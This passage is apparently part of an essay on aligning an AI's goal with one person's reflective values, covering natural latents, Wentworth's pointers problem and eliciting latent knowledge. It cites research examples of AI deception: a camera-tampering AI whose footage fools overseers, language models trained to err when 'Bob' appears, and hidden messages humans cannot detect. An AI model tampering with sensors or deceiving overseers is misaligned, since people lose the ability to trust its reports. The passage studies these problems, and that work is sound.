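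Feedback from Alice has limits too. In another of Christiano's examples, someone strongly dislikes texts that contain hidden messages but can't tell them apart from other texts. He used it to argue that an AI with a complete description of a person's values might still be unable to judge how good a particular action is. If Alice were that person, anyone could check whether she approved of a text, but her approval wouldn't show that she would approve if she knew what was in it. Christiano was pessimistic about abstractly defined goals in general and wanted them at best as a fallback, in case no approach with more direct feedback worked.

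### What a designer could test

| Part of the pointer | A possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The link to Alice | Teach Alice something that changes her mind, and check that the AI's goal changes with it | Whether the link survives tampering |
| Her answers on a given day | Compare predictions with answers kept out of training | Questions nobody thought to ask |
| A week of thought | Give Alice a hard question and a week, then compare | Anything that takes longer than a week |
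| Change over decades | Train on her answers up to one date and predict later ones | Whether centuries of reflection resemble ordinary ageing |
| A procedure that extracts values | Run it on artificial agents with known values | Whether it works on people |
| A thousand years of reflection | None | Everything |

The daily test is easy to run but can't establish the accuracy that a long deliberation might need. If a model matches Alice on all n independent questions, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Thirty thousand matches would put the rate below one in 10,000. Establishing a rate below one in a hundred million, which a million-decision deliberation might need, would take 300 million matches. At one question every ten seconds for eight hours a day, Alice would need about 285 years to answer them.

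She would also contradict herself long before then. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. A tester would therefore have to compare probabilities instead of counting matches, which would take even more data.

QACI uses a week of thought as its unit, and a designer could test the AI's prediction for a week directly by comparing it with what the real Alice writes at the end. Fifty weekly predictions in a year, all correct, would bound the error rate at about 6%. To test predictions of change over decades, the designer could use old letters and diaries, as long as the language model had never read anything their writers wrote later. Many people have left such records, so this could show how well models predict changes of mind in general, but Alice herself would provide only one or two decades of evidence.

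A cautious designer would use the learned model only for questions similar to those she has tested it on, and send the rest to Alice. The designer would need a way to recognize unfamiliar questions. The form of the digital twins' answers would not help, because it was the same for new tasks as for old ones. The AI would also have to wait for Alice on every new question, and it would get her current opinion, not the one she would reach after long reflection.

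## Pointing at a variable inside a learned world model

The networks in the digital-twin studies were trained only to predict people's answers. A powerful AI would model far more. If it predicts the people around it well, something inside its model probably corresponds to Alice and to what she cares about. A designer could look for that variable and have the AI pursue whatever it indicates she wants. Nobody would have to write a description of the world, because the AI would use its own. But the designer would need to find the right variable, and find it again whenever the AI revised its model.

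### Values about things nobody observes

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that a person's values depend on latent variables in their own model of the world, and that an AI's model may contain nothing that matches them. Alice, for example, wants her neighbour to be happy, not just to smile, and happiness is something she infers rather than sees. She also cares about people she will never meet. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and who would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. There is no fact about ghosts for an AI to act on.

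An AI that uses Alice's model will predict badly because her model is poor, but if it uses its own model, the things she values may not be defined there. Giving the AI better physics doesn't help, because the mistake is in Alice's model. If she cares about ghosts, for example, even a perfect theory of particles won't include them.

Asking Alice doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the AI shows her pictures from possible worlds and she ranks them. She marks down worlds whose news reports show mass graves but misses killings that no picture shows, so the AI may learn that she wants killings kept out of the news. If she ranks the AI's actions instead, she has to predict their consequences, and her model of the world may have no place for some actions, just as a medieval person's had none for genetic engineering. Observing her choices isn't enough either, because nothing she does affects most strangers,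 so her behaviour cannot show how much their happiness matters to her. PreDCA's formula would leave these strangers out of her goal, because including them takes extra bits and explains none of her choices.

Wentworth thinks many concepts are more likely than ghosts to appear in another mind's model. Trees occur in many places, and studying one tree tells you something about others, so a mind with a very different model would still have reason to notice trees. He and David Lorell later worked out a condition under which two models must share a variable.

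### When two models have to share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who give the same probabilities to some observed data but explain the data with different latent variables. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
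- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. Someone can measure it from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Once they know the temperature, they learn nothing about the molecules in one chunk by observing the molecules in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the designer's variable Λ meets the redundancy condition and the AI's variable M meets the mediation condition, then M determines Λ. Either part, X₁ or X₂, is enough to work out Λ. If M did not determine Λ, X₁ would still give someone who knew M new information about X₂, which mediation rules out. When both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

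They also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. The AI could use X₁ as its variable, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. It could use X₂ for the same reason. A designer who wants Λ to be translatable into every model the AI might adopt therefore needs a Λ that can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. Write H(Λ | M) for the entropy of Λ given M, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who knows M. The mediation error ε_med is the number of bits that X₁ still gives about X₂ to someone who knows M. The redundancy errors are ε₁ = H(Λ | X₁) and ε₂ = H(Λ | X₂). Then

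H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

so small errors in the conditions leave only a small uncertainty in the translation.

### Two batches of coin flips

Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If the bias is 0.6, the batches might contain 612 and 591 heads, giving estimates of 0.612 and 0.591. Two estimates like these typically differ by about 0.02. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches, but neither batch determines it exactly.

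The designer therefore needs a coarser variable. Wentworth and Lorell use the median of the first batch, which is essentially whether it contained more heads or more tails. The first batch determines this exactly, so ε₁ is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and ε₂ is 0.058 bits if every bias was equally likely beforehand.

The AI can explain the flips in any way, such as by where the weight sits in the metal or by a demon with a fixed mood that pushes every flip. As long as its variable makes the batches independent and its predictions match the designer's, that variable leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority. (The paper's simpler bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, gives about 0.12.) This uncertainty is an average, and nearly all of it comes from coins that are almost fair. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, there is practically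 none.

The batches have about 3.9 bits in common, and the majority leaves out most of that. Finer variables capture more of this shared information but translate less well. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the 0.058 figure, and the other figures are approximate values for the same coin.

| The designer's variable | Bits of it that the other batch leaves open | Shared bits that it misses |
|---|---|---|
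| More heads or more tails | 0.058 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, to the nearest tenth | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

Larger batches allow finer rounding. With a million flips per batch, the two estimates differ by only about 0.0007. Grouping the data likewise matters because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

An earlier version of the theory allowed variables that the data determine only loosely, like the bias itself, but its guarantees were weaker. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a loose variable exists, a strict one does too. They later added that the proof had a "fatal flaw" and that the question is still open.

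### What the models must agree on

The theorem requires the two models to give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, agree on where to split the data, and each contain a variable that explains the connection between the parts. They can differ on everything else, including fundamental physics. Their predictions can be wrong as long as both models make the same ones. If a hidden magnet changes the flips and neither agent suspects it, their variables still match.

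This gives the designer a reason to expect that a variable she finds in one theory will carry over to later ones. The theorem shows when a map between models must exist, even to a model nobody has thought of yet, whereas De Blanc's method looks for the best map between two given models. If the old theory predicted both parts of the data correctly and a new theory explains the connection between them, the new theory's variables determine the old natural latent.

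Agreement on predictions is a strict requirement, though, and a powerful AI would presumably predict many things better than Alice does. Wentworth (2024) warned in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that even near-perfect agreement may not be enough. Suppose one model treats two files of a million random bits as unrelated, while another allows a one in a thousand chance that the second file is a copy of the first. If the files are in fact unrelated, the second model loses only 0.0014 bits by allowing for a copy. But in the second model the files share about 1,000 bits on average, so a mediating variable has to carry about 1,000 bits, while in the first model it doesn't have to carry any.

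The theorem also covers only what information a variable contains, not how hard that information is to extract. An AI could store a variable that determines the designer's variable, but in a form so scrambled that no computer could recover the designer's variable in practice. An exact description of every particle in a room determines whether someone there is happy, but nobody knows how to compute their happiness from it. The network that predicted orbits but could not learn the law of force may be a milder case, since a planet's acceleration can be calculated from its path.

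### Finding the variable in a real network

Wentworth and Lorell think minds usually end up sharing variables. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before they hear it. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who compared which items different networks treat as similar. Better networks agreed more, even when some had learned from images and others from text. But the best agreement between an image network and a text network was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

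Experiments from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether shared variables can be found inside trained networks. Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings, the lists of numbers networks use to represent passages, from one network's format into another's without any matched examples. This can only work if the networks arrange passages in similar ways. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, several times on the same network and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared across runs. Since the network was the same each time, the result casts doubt on the tool rather than on the idea of shared variables. But a designer would need a tool of this kind to find the feature that stands for Alice's wishes.

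If a model gives the same answers as a person, that is weak evidence that it uses the same variables. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. In one of their examples, a model correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme would rarely make that mistake. Similarly, a model could define fairness as Alice does but apply it quite differently.

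*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is an earlier statement of this translation problem. It describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show and picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the AI's model represents the tampering even though the footage doesn't show it. The obvious remedy is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions about the first network's internal state, using cases where people know the answers. But a reporter that translates what the internal state represents would pass this training, and so would one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and people can't label those cases.

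In early 2022 ARC paid $274,000 in prizes for proposed solutions. None solved the problem in general, and ARC moved on to a broader theory of how to explain what networks do. Christiano had argued in a talk that extracting a model's knowledge would solve much of the problem of deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to put it into words.

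Experiments in such straightforward cases have gone fairly well. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes usually found the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' performance with and without "Bob" in the question, but only 75% on questions harder than the ones used to fit it. The drop matters for a pointer because what Alice would conclude after long reflection is a much harder question than any a designer could label.

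*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. One network puts a language model's internal activity into words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from those words. A good reconstruction shows that the words carry the information, but the designer could still misread them.

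### From Alice's traits to her conclusions

Suppose tools could find any variable in the AI's model. Alice's present traits could meet both of the theorem's conditions. Let X₁ be the messages she wrote this year and X₂ her friends' descriptions of her. Both reflect that she speaks Dutch, hates cruelty to animals and rarely changes her plans. Any model that explains why the messages fit the descriptions must contain these traits in some form, whether it describes Alice as neurons, as quantum fields or in some way nobody has thought of. The theorem does not guarantee this for a trait that shows in only one place. For example, if Alice once kept a difficult promise and told nobody, her friends' descriptions will not reflect it.

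She never actually reflects for a thousand years, so the conclusions she would reach leave no traces. Two models could share all the traits above and agree on every message and every description, yet still disagree about those conclusions.

The guarantee would extend to Alice's conclusion if a fixed rule determined it from traits that leave traces, but the errors would add up. If the conclusion depended on 1,000 yes/no traits, and the AI's model had an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about each, the total uncertainty could reach 58 bits, as much as if coin tosses had decided 58 of the traits. As with the almost fair coins, the uncertain traits would be the ones on which Alice is nearly evenly divided, and those may determine where long reflection leads her.

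The designer would also need the rule for how traits turn into conclusions, which is a relation between variables. In their progress report *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell write that natural latents may show which variables belong in high-level laws but don't reveal much about how those variables are related.

Yudkowsky doubts that even the traits would carry over. In a comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he expects AI models to share some purely predictive concepts with people, such as electrons. He expects much less overlap in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. An AI that has nothing like effort, for example, might have no category for "easy to understand". He considers human values heavily reflective, along with coherent extrapolated volition, his name for what people would want if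 they knew more and thought for longer. Wentworth thinks there is a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien AI concepts will be, and would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable if so.

One commenter replied that reflective concepts can be rewritten as facts about the speaker. To an AI, Alice's mind is part of the environment, and "easy for Alice to understand" is a fact about her that is evident from where she gets stuck. This seems like a good answer for the traits she has now.

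Another commenter went further, with less confidence, and suggested that an AI that predicts people well may have an explicit variable for where their reflection is heading, since anyone who watches a cousin grow up has some idea in advance of what the cousin will come to value. By analogy, it is easier to predict students' mistakes in a maths problem if you know the correct answer. A sceptic in the same discussion thought that people's wishes aren't coherent enough to extend far beyond familiar circumstances.

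The cousin example supports a variable for the reflection people actually do over years or decades, because millions of people have grown up and left evidence of how they changed. The maths example works because the problem has a correct answer, or at least a limited set of them. Unless ethics does too, the AI's variable for the end point of her reflection is a guess that no data can correct.

The theory has also rarely been applied to concepts like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by someone learning the theory, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs and biased coins and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from a ball to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter suggested adding honesty, and asked whether it is dishonest to set an ant trap, which the ants take for food. Most people would say no, because they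 don't regard ants as partners in a conversation, and the commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might regard people in the same way. Such an AI could share the human concept of honesty exactly and still not apply it to Alice. A goal that refers to Alice's judgment handles this case better than one that refers to honesty, because it depends on whether she would object to the deception.
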